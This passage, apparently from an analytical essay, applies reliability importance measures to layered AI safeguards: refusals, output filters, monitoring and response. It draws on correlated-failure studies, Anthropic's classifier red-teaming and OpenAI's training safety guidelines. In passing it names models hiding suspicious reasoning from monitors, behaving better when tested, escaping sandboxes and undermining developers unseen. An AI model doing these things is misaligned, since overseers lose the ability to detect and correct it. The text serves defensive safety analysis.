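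Marseguerra and Zio (2004) applied the measure to the system that protects a reactor by shutting it down, in *Monte Carlo estimation of the differential importance measure*. They estimated the scores from random simulations of the system, with little extra computation. Marseguerra, Zio and Podofillini (2005) did similar work on the sprays that cool a reactor's containment building, in *First-order differential sensitivity analysis of a nuclear safety system*, and showed with an example how the scores can guide changes in design and operation.

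Maintenance planners routinely deal with large changes, since a component out of service has a failure probability of 1. For these decisions, *Importance measures in risk‐informed decision making* (2011) recommends the risk increase factor, another name for risk achievement worth, and a generalized version called risk gain. It also defines the measures precisely for cases where several components are out at once.

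Recent work has moved toward simulations that include the physics of the system as well as its fault tree. Borgonovo and Smith (2025), in *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations*, tested a system with two parallel lines, each with a pump and a valve. They ran it 50,000 times and calculated the older importance measures by counting failures in the recorded results, so they didn't have to rerun the simulation for each component. With 500,000 runs, their estimates of Birnbaum importance were 0.105 to 0.106. The exact values are 0.108 for the pumps and 0.105 for the valves. (They print 0.116 for all four, which appears to be a slip.)

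They did not calculate interactions, and they left common-cause failures for later work. An analyst could estimate joint importance from the same records by sorting the runs into its four cases and comparing how often the system failed in each. The exact joint importance is 0.91 for the two pumps, which overlap, and −0.11 for a pump and the valve on its own line, which depend on each other. Both pumps fail in about 240 of 50,000 runs, which is enough for an estimate. Two independent components that each fail once in a thousand runs would fail together about once in a million, so this method would need far more runs for highly reliable parts.

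## What if several safeguards fail for the same reason?

Every number in the invented case so far depends on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. But a developer may train the model's refusals and the output filter on similar examples, so a request that gets past one also tends to get past the other. The risk can then be several times higher even though each safeguard fails no more often than before.

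### Dependence and interaction

Two safeguards are statistically dependent if they tend to fail on the same occasions. This is easy to confuse with interaction, but either can occur without the other.

In the invented case, refusals and the filter interact strongly (J is 0.58) even though they fail independently. Safeguards can also have dependent failures without interacting. Suppose a company runs a fraud filter on one product and a spam filter on another, both on the same servers. An outage stops both, so their failures are dependent. The filters still do not interact, because the total harm is the harm from fraud plus the harm from spam.

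The four cases behind J show what dependence does to the risk. Suppose both overall failure rates stay fixed, but the safeguards fail together more often than chance predicts. The excess is the covariance, P(both fail) − p₁p₂. The case where neither fails becomes more common by the same amount, and the two cases where only one fails each become less common by that amount. The risk therefore changes by the covariance times Q₁₁ − Q₁₀ − Q₀₁ + Q₀₀, which is J:

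Q = Q(independent) + covariance × J₁₂

This holds as long as the rest of the system fails independently of the pair. If two safeguards overlap, a tendency to fail together raises the risk. If they depend on each other, it lowers the risk. Suppose every monitoring failure fell on an attempt that the response team would have ignored. At least one of the two safeguards would then fail on 40% of attempts instead of 58%, and the risk would fall from 0.0116 to 0.008. If two safeguards do not interact, a tendency to fail together leaves the expected harm unchanged, though it can concentrate the harm in a few bad days.

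Studies of AI systems usually report a correlation instead of a covariance. The covariance is the correlation times √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this identity to calculate how often two safeguards fail on the same prompt.

The sign of J keeps its meaning when failures are dependent, but Armstrong found that covariance terms can then appear in the formula, which makes the values harder to calculate. The meaning seems to stay the same because J compares the risk in each of the four cases, regardless of how often each case occurs. Covariance matters when the analyst differentiates the total risk, because a better filter may also change how often the filter and refusals fail together.

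Later papers give exact values for particular kinds of dependence. *Joint Reliability Importance in Coherent Systems With Exchangeable Dependent Components* (Eryilmaz, Oruc and Oger, 2016) derives a formula for parts that are dependent but interchangeable, so that any two are as likely to fail together as any other two. AI safeguards are rarely interchangeable in this way, since a filter and a response team fail at different rates and for different reasons.

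Arriaza, Navarro and colleagues (2024) allow the parts to differ in *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components*. They score a part by how much of the variation in the system's lifetime an analyst could predict from that part's lifetime alone. When parts are dependent, one can score highly because it tends to fail along with a more important part. The score is useful for diagnosis, but it doesn't show how much a repair would help.

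### One safeguard, several scores

When failures are dependent, the probabilities in the risk formula also become conditional. Borgonovo points out that a score therefore applies to an event within a cut set and no longer to a component.

Suppose that refusals and the filter still fail 20% and 10% of the time overall, but fail together on 5.8% of attempts instead of 2%. The filter then misses 29% of the outputs that the model should have refused to write, and 5% of the rest. Only the 29% affects the risk, but the analyst can arrive at the 5.8% in two ways:

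| How the analyst calculates the joint failures | Birnbaum, refusals | Birnbaum, filter |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal failures (0.2) × filter misses among them (0.29) | 0.168 | 0.116 |
| Filter misses (0.1) × refusal failures among them (0.58) | 0.058 | 0.336 |

Both calculations give the same risk, but they rank the safeguards in opposite orders. The filter's 0.116 measures the effect of improving the filter on requests the model has failed to refuse. Its 0.336 measures the effect of lowering its overall miss rate while the share of its misses that coincide with refusal failures stays the same. A developer who sees only the scores cannot tell which change they refer to.

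The filter is also in two cut sets, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. If users who encode their messages also tend to escape monitoring, the filter's miss rate is higher in the first cut set than in the second, and it has a separate score in each.

### Making the shared cause a basic event

The standard remedy is to add the shared cause to the fault tree as a basic event. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, describes this for two barriers. The shared cause has its own probability of defeating both, and each barrier has a separate probability of failing when the shared cause is absent.

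In the invented case, let S be a kind of request that neither the model nor the filter recognises, because the developer trained both on the same examples. S has probability 0.05. Refusals fail for other reasons on 15.8% of the remaining attempts, and the filter on 5.3%. The overall rates are unchanged, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 = 0.2 and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 = 0.1. Write s for the probability of S, and a and b for the two separate rates:

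Q = (s + (1 − s)ab)(c + d − cd) = 0.0579 × 0.58 = 0.0336

The risk is nearly three times the earlier 0.0116, and the correlation between the two failures is 0.32. The system now has four minimal cut sets, {S, C}, {S, D}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, where A and B stand for the separate failures. All five events are independent, so the DIM works as before.

| Event | Probability | Birnbaum | DIM, equal absolute changes (H1) | DIM, equal percentage changes (H2) |
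|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: shared cause | 0.05 | 0.575 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| A: model fails to refuse for another reason | 0.158 | 0.029 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| B: filter misses for another reason | 0.053 | 0.087 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| C: monitoring fails to flag | 0.3 | 0.035 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| D: team fails to act | 0.4 | 0.041 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

S ranks first under both conventions. Under H2, refusals and the filter each scored 0.358 when all failures were independent, and now each scores 0.07 for its separate failures. The combined score of monitoring and response rises from 0.28 to 0.41. S does not affect them, and 2.9 times as many attempts now reach them, so improving either one removes 2.9 times as much risk.

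The H1 share is a poor guide to how serious the shared cause is. If S had a probability of 0.01, the risk would be 0.0158, and S would still account for 74% of the DIM under H1, but its share under H2 would fall to 15%. The H1 share barely changes because a one-point change in the probability of S has nearly the same effect whether S is rare or common. The developer also has to estimate the probability of S, and the H2 share is sensitive to that estimate.

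The scores still add up to 1 across events, but no longer across safeguards. The filter can fail through S or B, so its H2 score is 0.52, and refusals also score 0.52. Adding the scores for monitoring and response brings the total to 1.45, because S counts toward both refusals and the filter. To score refusals and the filter as a pair, the analyst adds S, A and B once each, which gives 0.59.

Eliminating the separate failures of refusals and the filter, so that they failed only through S, would cut the risk by only 14%, to 0.029. Removing S and leaving the separate failures as they are would cut it by 86%, to 0.0048. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for layered AI guardrails, gives a general version of this limit. As the miss rates of the individual layers approach zero, the bound on the chance that all of them miss approaches the probability of the common cause, so adding layers of the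 same kind cannot bring the bound below that probability. A layer that the common cause doesn't affect, such as the response team here, still reduces the risk.

### Do AI safeguards fail together?

Testing each safeguard separately cannot reveal S, because the safeguards' overall failure rates are the same with or without it. An analyst has to run both safeguards on the same cases. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) did this with five systems that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. Yang ran them on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text. The other four were language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, that read the action and gave a verdict.

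Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their failures were independent, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those models, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

If a single shared cause explained all the dependence between two safeguards, its probability s would follow from 1 − s = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / P(neither fails), where p₁ and p₂ are the safeguards' overall failure probabilities. For the two current models Yang tested, this gives s = 0.048, so the invented shared cause, with probability 0.05, is about as strong as the dependence he measured. However, his cases were authored examples, and nobody was adapting their actions to get past the checks.

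The contrast between rules and models is less certain than these figures suggest. Yang found no correlation between the rules and any of the models, but his samples were too small to show that they were independent. The rules missed 53% of a set of cloud and infrastructure actions they were not written for, and the gap between rule pairs and model pairs on that set was unclear.

His results also depended on how he counted verdicts that referred an action to a human. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions. It missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if those referrals count as caught, and 9.8% if they count as not stopped. The lower figure is fair only if someone acts on the referrals.

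### What the shared cause might be

Several kinds of shared cause could produce these figures, and some are easier for the developer to remove than others. Two models may have learned the same blind spot from similar training data, or some requests may be harder for any safeguard to catch.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to separate the effects of request difficulty and safeguard similarity on shared failures. They tested seven safeguards on an open language model released in 2023, using an attacker who sought 100 kinds of harmful answer and adapted to each safeguard. One dedicated classifier blocked nearly everything. Among the other six, the average correlation between failures was 0.585. It fell to 0.171 once they accounted for how easily the attacker got each kind of answer without a safeguard, so difficulty explained 71% of the correlation.

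The attacker adapted to each safeguard separately, so the safeguards faced different prompts for the same request. The correlation shows which kinds of request get through, but an analyst cannot use it to calculate how often a single prompt defeats two safeguards. Yang's checks all faced the same cases, and the share that difficulty explained ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured difficulty and counted misses.

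A DIM of 0.45 for S identifies the best place to work only if the developer can change S. A developer can make a blind spot in the training data less likely by using different data for the filter. But the difficulty of requests depends partly on the people making them, and if they learn which requests work, the probability of S rises even if the safeguards stay the same.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

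Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on rating job applicants. In one set of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

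Models from the same company agreed more, by 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. Accuracy had a larger effect than company in the first set, where the regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Choosing a filter from another company may therefore remove only a small part of the shared cause, particularly if both models are among the best available. Yang's tests support this, since in the stricter count, pairs of models from different companies were only slightly less correlated in their effect than pairs from one company.

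The 60% is the chance that two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not the chance that they fail together. A filter that only allows or blocks can make only one mistake on a harmful output, allowing it. For two such filters, the relevant figure is therefore how often both are wrong, as in Yang's study.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which has the same structure as a set of redundant safeguards because an applicant gets no interview only if every firm's model rejects them. Each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its language model rates highest. If 20 firms rated applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

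### Monitors that resemble the system they watch

Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another, because the checker will accept a mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that models grading other models' answers overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark 39 other models' answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. They measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answers beyond what their accuracy would predict. Models got higher marks from markers that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tend to resemble good markers, so the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the correlation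 was still between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the marker.

In one case, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the marker, judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, where the researchers had the correct answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

Neither study tested a monitor looking for harmful conduct in a system built on the same base model as the monitor. Marking exam answers depends on knowledge, while a monitor may need to recognise intent, so the size of the effect could be quite different. Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which suggests the problem will not go away as monitors improve.

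The four-case formula shows which pairs matter most if a shared base model makes safeguards fail together. In the invented case, suppose that S defeats refusals and monitoring instead of refusals and the filter, and that the overall failure rates stay the same. The covariance is 0.029 and J is only 0.06, so the risk rises by 0.0018, or 15%. The rise is small because the independent filter still catches most of what the shared cause lets through. If S defeats refusals, the filter and monitoring, the risk rises to 0.054, nearly five times the original figure. S alone is then a minimal cut set, because the response team never receives a flag.

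*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes a version of this argument for software. If the same kind of model writes a program, defends it and tests it, a flaw that the model tends to introduce is likely to be one that it also fails to notice or test for.

### Do alignment methods fail together?

The safeguards discussed so far act while a system is in use. Developers also rely on alignment methods, which are ways of training or designing a system so that it does what people intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether these methods would fail under the same conditions. They give the example of ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, it is 10%.

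They then compared seven methods against seven conditions in which a method might fail, such as sudden jumps in capability, or systems that pretend to share their developers' goals. Three of the methods train a system on feedback from people, another AI system or a weaker model. They judged that the same five conditions threaten all three. Six of the seven methods could fail if a system behaves well in training but generalises badly to new situations. The exception is a proposal to build systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals.

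In a fault tree, a condition that defeats every method would be a cut set with one event. Dung and Mai use a weaker definition of a failure condition, which only has to give a method a non-negligible chance of failing, so all the methods can share a condition without all failing at once. Their comparison can suggest where to draw shared causes in the tree, but it can't provide a DIM or a covariance because it gives no probabilities.

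They call the analysis exploratory, and parts of it conflict. Their table marks iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as safe from deception and from collusion between systems, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also recommend combining debate between AI systems with methods that alter a model's internal representations, because the two share almost no weaknesses. The one shared weakness in the table is bad generalisation from training.

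### Replacing a good safeguard with a more independent one

Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour methods that fail differently from existing ones, even over methods that fail less often. This holds for the filter in the invented case, which misses 10% of harmful outputs overall with the shared cause. Replacing it with a filter that missed 20%, but failed independently of refusals, would lower the risk from 0.0336 to 0.0232. Such a replacement would lower the risk as long as it missed less than 29%.

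According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, two protection channels can be less vulnerable to a common cause of failure if they measure different physical quantities, or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. For AI guardrails, *SAGE* recommends using different vendors, training data and types of input. Yang's results suggest that combining safeguards with different mechanisms, such as rules and a language model, works better than combining safeguards from different vendors.

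His rules also show the limit of the approach. They missed about 6% of harmful actions in the two collections their developers had used to improve them, well below the 29%. On the cloud and infrastructure actions they missed 53%, and a filter with that miss rate would raise the risk in the invented case to 0.061 even if its failures were independent.

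## Can these measures be computed for AI safeguards today?

A developer could compute these measures now for some of its safeguards, mainly filters that read the same text. The calculation needs a model of how the safeguards combine, and failure probabilities for each safeguard and for combinations of them. Developers know how they have connected their own filters, and they estimate failure rates by red teaming, which means paying people to attack their systems. Results for combinations are the scarcest, and even a careful test can leave out the one combination that would reveal an interaction.

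A brief search found no published work that applies the DIM or joint importance to AI safeguards. The closest result was *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024), which uses neural networks to calculate Fussell-Vesely scores for engineering fault trees. Testers can measure an interaction without drawing a fault tree, so the mathematics is not the obstacle.

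### Switching safeguards on and off

The four-case formula for J compares the risk when each of two safeguards either fails for certain or works perfectly. Testers can produce certain failure by switching a safeguard off. They can't produce perfect operation, because a safeguard that is on still fails at its usual rate. In the invented case, with monitoring and the response team running as normal, they would find these rates for refusals and the filter:

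| Refusals | Filter | Attempts that end in harm |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.58 |
| on | off | 0.116 |
| off | on | 0.058 |
| on | on | 0.0116 |

Combining the rates with the signs from the formula gives 0.58 − 0.116 − 0.058 + 0.0116 = 0.4176. This is less than J (0.58) because switching a safeguard off changes nothing on attempts where it would have failed anyway. The two safeguards interact only on the 72% of attempts (0.8 × 0.9) where both would have worked. Dividing 0.4176 by 0.72 gives 0.58, which equals J.

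The method still works if the two safeguards tend to fail together, as long as the rest of the system fails independently of them. With the shared cause from the previous section, refusals and the filter both work on 75.8% of attempts. The four rates then combine to 0.44, and dividing by 0.758 gives 0.58 again.

For monitoring and the response team, the harm rate is 0.02 if either or both are off and 0.0116 if both are on. The combination is −0.0084. Switching both on removes 42% of the harm, so both work on 42% of attempts, and −0.0084 / 0.42 gives the correct J of −0.02. But the Birnbaum values depend on how often each one fails, which can't be worked out from the harm rates. All four rates would be the same if monitoring failed 40% of the time and the team 30%, instead of the other way round. So the testers also have to record whether monitoring flagged the user and whether the team acted.

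Four safeguards have 2⁴ = 16 on-and-off configurations, and computing every interaction requires all of them. Computing only the pairwise interactions requires 11: one with everything on, four with one safeguard off and six with two off. Starting with everything off and switching on one or two at a time also takes 11, but it measures how each pair interacts when the other safeguards are absent. J would then be 1 instead of 0.58 for refusals and the filter, and −1 instead of −0.02 for monitoring and response.

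A developer planning upgrades can compare the old and new versions of each safeguard instead of switching each one off and on. The combination of the four rates then equals J multiplied by both changes, which is the interaction, so the developer doesn't have to estimate a failure probability. The total-order scores for four upgrades take 10 configurations, as in the risk model.

### How many attempts a test needs

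A rate r measured on n attempts has a sampling variance of r(1 − r)/n. If testers use fresh attempts for each configuration, the variance of the interaction estimate is the sum of the variances of the four rates.

Suppose the developer wants a standard error of one third of the value it is estimating. Estimating the present risk of 0.0116 takes about 770 attempts. Estimating the interaction between monitoring and response takes about 9,000 attempts in each of four configurations, or 36,000 in total. It takes more because the interaction is smaller than the risk, and three of the four rates used to calculate it are larger than the risk and so have larger variances. Upgrades take even more attempts, with nearly 28,000 per configuration needed to measure the interaction between halving the refusal failure rate and halving the filter's miss rate.

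A developer can save attempts by switching off refusals and the filter while testing monitoring and response. Every attempt then reaches monitoring and response, and 13 attempts with both on give the same relative precision. The developer multiplies the result by the share of attempts that normally get past refusals and the filter, 0.02, which it has to measure separately. This assumes that these attempts are no harder to flag than the rest.

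Another way is to run every safeguard on the same attempts, record each verdict, and calculate the result of any configuration from those records. In the invented case, this would take about 1,060 attempts instead of 36,000. Yang's test had this design, and his results imply that two of the language models caught the same 84.2% of harmful actions. If either model can block an action, adding the second to the first reduces the share that gets through by only 5.3 percentage points, compared with 89.5 points if the second worked alone.

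Recorded verdicts are less useful when one safeguard changes another's input. For example, a model without refusal training writes different answers, so testers have to run that version separately. People who adapt to a defence also change the probabilities that testers are measuring.

### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

The AI company Anthropic has published a test that adds safeguards one after another. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models to recognise requests and answers about weapons that could cause mass casualties. They generated the training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

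They compared four configurations on a random tenth of the prompts from a red-teaming programme, in which participants had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safety training.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
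| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier removes 12 percentage points and the output classifier 1.5, but these figures depend on the order in which the researchers added them. In the text, they give no rate for safety training with only the output classifier, which is the one other rate needed to calculate the interaction between the classifiers. If that rate is x, the interaction is 14 − 2 − x + 0.5, or 12.5 − x percentage points. Because either classifier can block an exchange, x could be from 0.5 to 12.5, so the interaction could be from zero to 12 points. If the classifiers failed independently, x would be 3.5 and the interaction 9 points.

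The 14% also understates the failure probability of safety training. Sharma and colleagues think the rates were low even without safety training because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. Safety training failed to stop about 14/16, or 88%, of the attacks that work on a model without it. In a second, automated test, which used only prompts that had worked on a model without safety training, 86% worked on a safety-trained model and fewer than 5% worked with both classifiers. A fault tree needs the 88% or the 86%, because it starts from an attempt that would cause harm if nothing stopped it.

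Failure rates also depend on how strictly the developer sets a safeguard. The red-teamed prototype had low attack rates, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have deployed it. A later version, which Anthropic tested with rules about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also found failures that a simple fault tree would omit. Because of a software error in the prototype, participants could receive up to 128 tokens (fragments of text) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked but the system did not act on the flag, so the failure resembles event D in the invented case more than event B. Timing can matter even when the software works as intended. In a check on 10,000 outputs, the later system blocked 96.70% of the attempts, but this includes the 1.17% of attempts that it stopped only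 after the user had seen something harmful. If every unblocked output was harmful, counting these late blocks as failures raises the failure rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

### Comparing whole systems

Anthropic's next paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), compares four complete systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found in red teaming. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the target questions.

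| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

An analyst can't calculate importance scores from this table, because each row differs from the others in several ways. The four systems guarded three different Claude models, and the researchers changed the target questions and the payments to participants between rounds. The counts are also small. If the first and last systems were equally strong, a result at least as favourable to the last would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Even this figure assumes that queries are independent, although one person may send hundreds of variations on the same idea. Cunningham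 and colleagues have other evidence of improvement, since participants found four attacks that worked on every target question against the first system and none against the last.

The rate in the last column measures how much searching it takes to find an attack that works. It isn't a failure probability either, because someone who has found an attack can use it again. A risk model would need both the rate of discovery and the chance that a known attack still works. Only the rate has a unit, so the analyst would have to score the two with equal percentage changes (H2) or with total-order importance.

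### The same classifiers can overlap or depend on each other

The production system uses a probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and reads the guarded model's internal activity as the model generates text. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe and two external classifiers, singly and in pairs, on about 7,000 exchanges from red teaming. They set every system to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe paired with the larger external classifier did best and clearly beat either one alone. Pairing the two external classifiers helped only a little. The two external classifiers' scores also correlated more with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's. Yang found a similar contrast between written rules and language models.

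These tests come close to the on-and-off design, but Cunningham and colleagues show most of the rates only in plots, without printing the numbers. The probe alone let through about 1.4%. They also chose each pair's weights on the same exchanges they used to score it, which slightly overstates the pairs' performance, although equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

The pairs average their classifiers' scores, so an AND condition does not describe them. Averaging can let through an exchange that one classifier alone would have blocked, and it can block an exchange that neither would have blocked alone. In a fault tree, such a pair is best treated as one basic event with its own measured rate.

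If the overall refusal rate is fixed, the setting a classifier uses when it is "on" can depend on which other classifiers are on. If either of two classifiers could block an exchange and each refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, together they could refuse up to 0.2%. To stay at 0.1%, the developer would have to make each one more lenient, so each would miss more attacks than it did alone. The measured gain from adding the second classifier would therefore be reduced by the loss from relaxing the first.

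In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more, which makes the decision. An attack gets through if the first stage doesn't pass it on or the second stage clears it, so the two stages depend on each other in the same way as monitoring and response. Suppose the filter in the invented case is a cascade whose stages miss 4% and 6.25% of harmful outputs. Together they miss 10%, and J for the two stages is −0.116. If the developer rewired them so that either could block an output, they would miss 0.25%, and J would be +0.116.

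The rewired version would use more compute, because the compute-heavy classifier would have to process every exchange, and would refuse more harmless requests. In the production system, the probe passed on only about 5.5% of traffic, and the system used about a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier in the second row of the table. The probe also contributes 55% of the final score for the exchanges it passes on, so it affects both stages. An analyst needs to know these details before drawing the tree, and a list of safeguards doesn't include them.

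### Quantitative models of AI risk

When developers can't easily switch safeguards on and off, they can instead calculate interactions from a risk model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a framework based on the method used in nuclear engineering, which estimates the likelihood and severity of harm by tracing the pathways that lead to it. The paper adapts the method partly because AI systems adjust to new contexts and it is hard to see how they work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites the international standard for fault tree analysis and the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds.

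*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents attack scenarios as Bayesian networks (also called belief networks). It estimates the risk with and without attackers using AI, and calculates how much of the increase is due to each risk factor. Total-order importance is used to answer the same kind of question, but the change scored here is a gain in attackers' abilities instead of a change in a developer's safeguards.

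Each factor's importance score depends on how the analyst handles interactions. As an invented example, suppose AI doubles the number of attacks and makes each one 50% more likely to succeed, so expected harm triples. The extra attacks alone would account for 50% of the increase and the higher success rate alone for 25%. The remaining 25% occurs only because both changed. Total-order importance counts that 25% toward both factors, so the number of attacks scores 75% and the success rate 50%.

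A Bayesian network could score safeguards in the same way if each one were represented separately in the network. The analyst would change several at once and rerun the model, so the recipe of 2n + 2 runs applies unchanged. Getting the probabilities is harder. Separate expert estimates of each safeguard's failure rate don't show how often two fail together, and a model that multiplies those estimates assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Its interaction scores would then come from how the analyst drew the network. Tests that switch safeguards on and off could check those scores.

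A small model in Sharma and colleagues shows how much assuming independence can matter. They treat a weapons project as a series of steps and assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, independently of the others. The chance of getting ten detailed answers is then 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If one attack worked on either all the steps or none, the chance would be 60%. They call the model illustrative and name independence as a simplification. That simplification fits poorly here because the classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field.

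*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report from September, lists among its open questions how to structure risk models, elicit estimates and validate results, and how finely a model should divide the risk. The last choice changes the DIM under equal absolute changes (H1).

### OpenAI's guidelines as a bundle

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any such run on a frontier model continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges they are hard to make as rigorous for AI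 as for aviation or nuclear power.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The guidelines cover only training, not later use of the model. These three safeguards fit a fault tree much like the invented one. Harm occurs if the model attempts something harmful, containment fails, and either monitoring misses the attempt or nothing stops the run in time.

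The guidelines propose an alert that both calls a person on duty and pauses the run automatically. The pause and the person overlap, because either can stop the run, but both depend on monitoring to raise the alert. Suppose the invented case also had an automatic pause that failed 10% of the time, independently of the response team. The chance that neither the team nor the pause acts on a flag would fall from 0.4 to 0.04, and the risk from 0.0116 to 0.0066. Perfect monitoring would remove 31% of the risk before this change and 88% of the remaining risk after it. A developer that added the pause but kept its old ranking of safeguards would underrate monitoring.

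One decision can also affect two layers in opposite directions. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intent. A model that loses reward for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it. A developer that let graders see the reasoning might see fewer harmful attempts in training while its monitors missed more of them. The two layers' contributions to the DIM would then have opposite signs, so the scores would no longer be ordinary shares.

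Each layer's failure probability is hard to estimate for a different reason. For alignment, a model may behave better when it recognises a test, so the measured failure rate may be too low. Under the guidelines, developers should track how often models notice that they are being tested and set limits on that rate.

Developers can get better figures from real use if they count attempts as well as harm. The commentator thezvi objects in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines do not treat a prevented attempt as an incident. In the invented case, a thousand attempts at misuse lead to about 12 cases of harm but 200 failures to refuse. A developer that recorded only the harm would have far less data on refusals, and it could not tell whether refusals or a later safeguard had stopped the other attempts.

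Containment is easier to test separately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to escape its sandboxes, the closed environments where it trains and tests models. The models try to escape because OpenAI tells them to, so the results measure containment without the protection of alignment. A model that tries to escape for its own reasons may choose different routes and may be better at avoiding the monitors. The layers could then fail together more often than separate tests suggest.

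The November post covers four layers: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model reaches more people. This would make sense if the safeguards overlap, since each then matters more when the other is weak. In the invented case, if the model failed to refuse 40% of attempts instead of 20%, the filter's Birnbaum importance would double to 0.232. A developer would therefore have to recalculate the scores at each stage.

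At each stage OpenAI also judges whether the combined protections are sufficient. This is a judgement about the total risk, so it doesn't require importance scores. OpenAI would need those scores if it found the protections insufficient and had to decide what to strengthen.

Outside assessors could supply some of the missing measurements. In November, thezvi reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations to examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers, whether strong tests can draw out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The evidence on these questions is not independent. If a model can undermine its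 developers without revealing its reasoning, finding no attempts in the internal records is weak evidence that there were none. A shared cause can therefore affect both the safeguards in a bundle and the evidence for them.

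## How should a bundle of safeguards be chosen?

A developer that can pay for two of four upgrades has six pairs to choose from. It can score each upgrade separately and add up the scores in each pair. It can buy the upgrade that reduces risk most and then the one that most reduces the remaining risk, a method computer scientists call greedy. Or it can calculate the risk that each pair would leave.

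In the invented case, if the upgrades cost the same, all three methods lead to the same pair for the plan that halves every failure probability: refusals and the filter. No other pair leaves less risk. The methods can give different answers when two safeguards are weak and depend on each other.

### Weak monitoring and a weak response team

Suppose monitoring misses 90% of misuse and the response team fails to act on 90% of flags, so together they fail 99% of the time. Refusals still fail 20% of the time and the filter 10%, so the risk is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.0198. The developer can halve the refusal failure rate, halve the filter failure rate, cut the monitoring failure rate to 10%, or cut the response failure rate to 10%.

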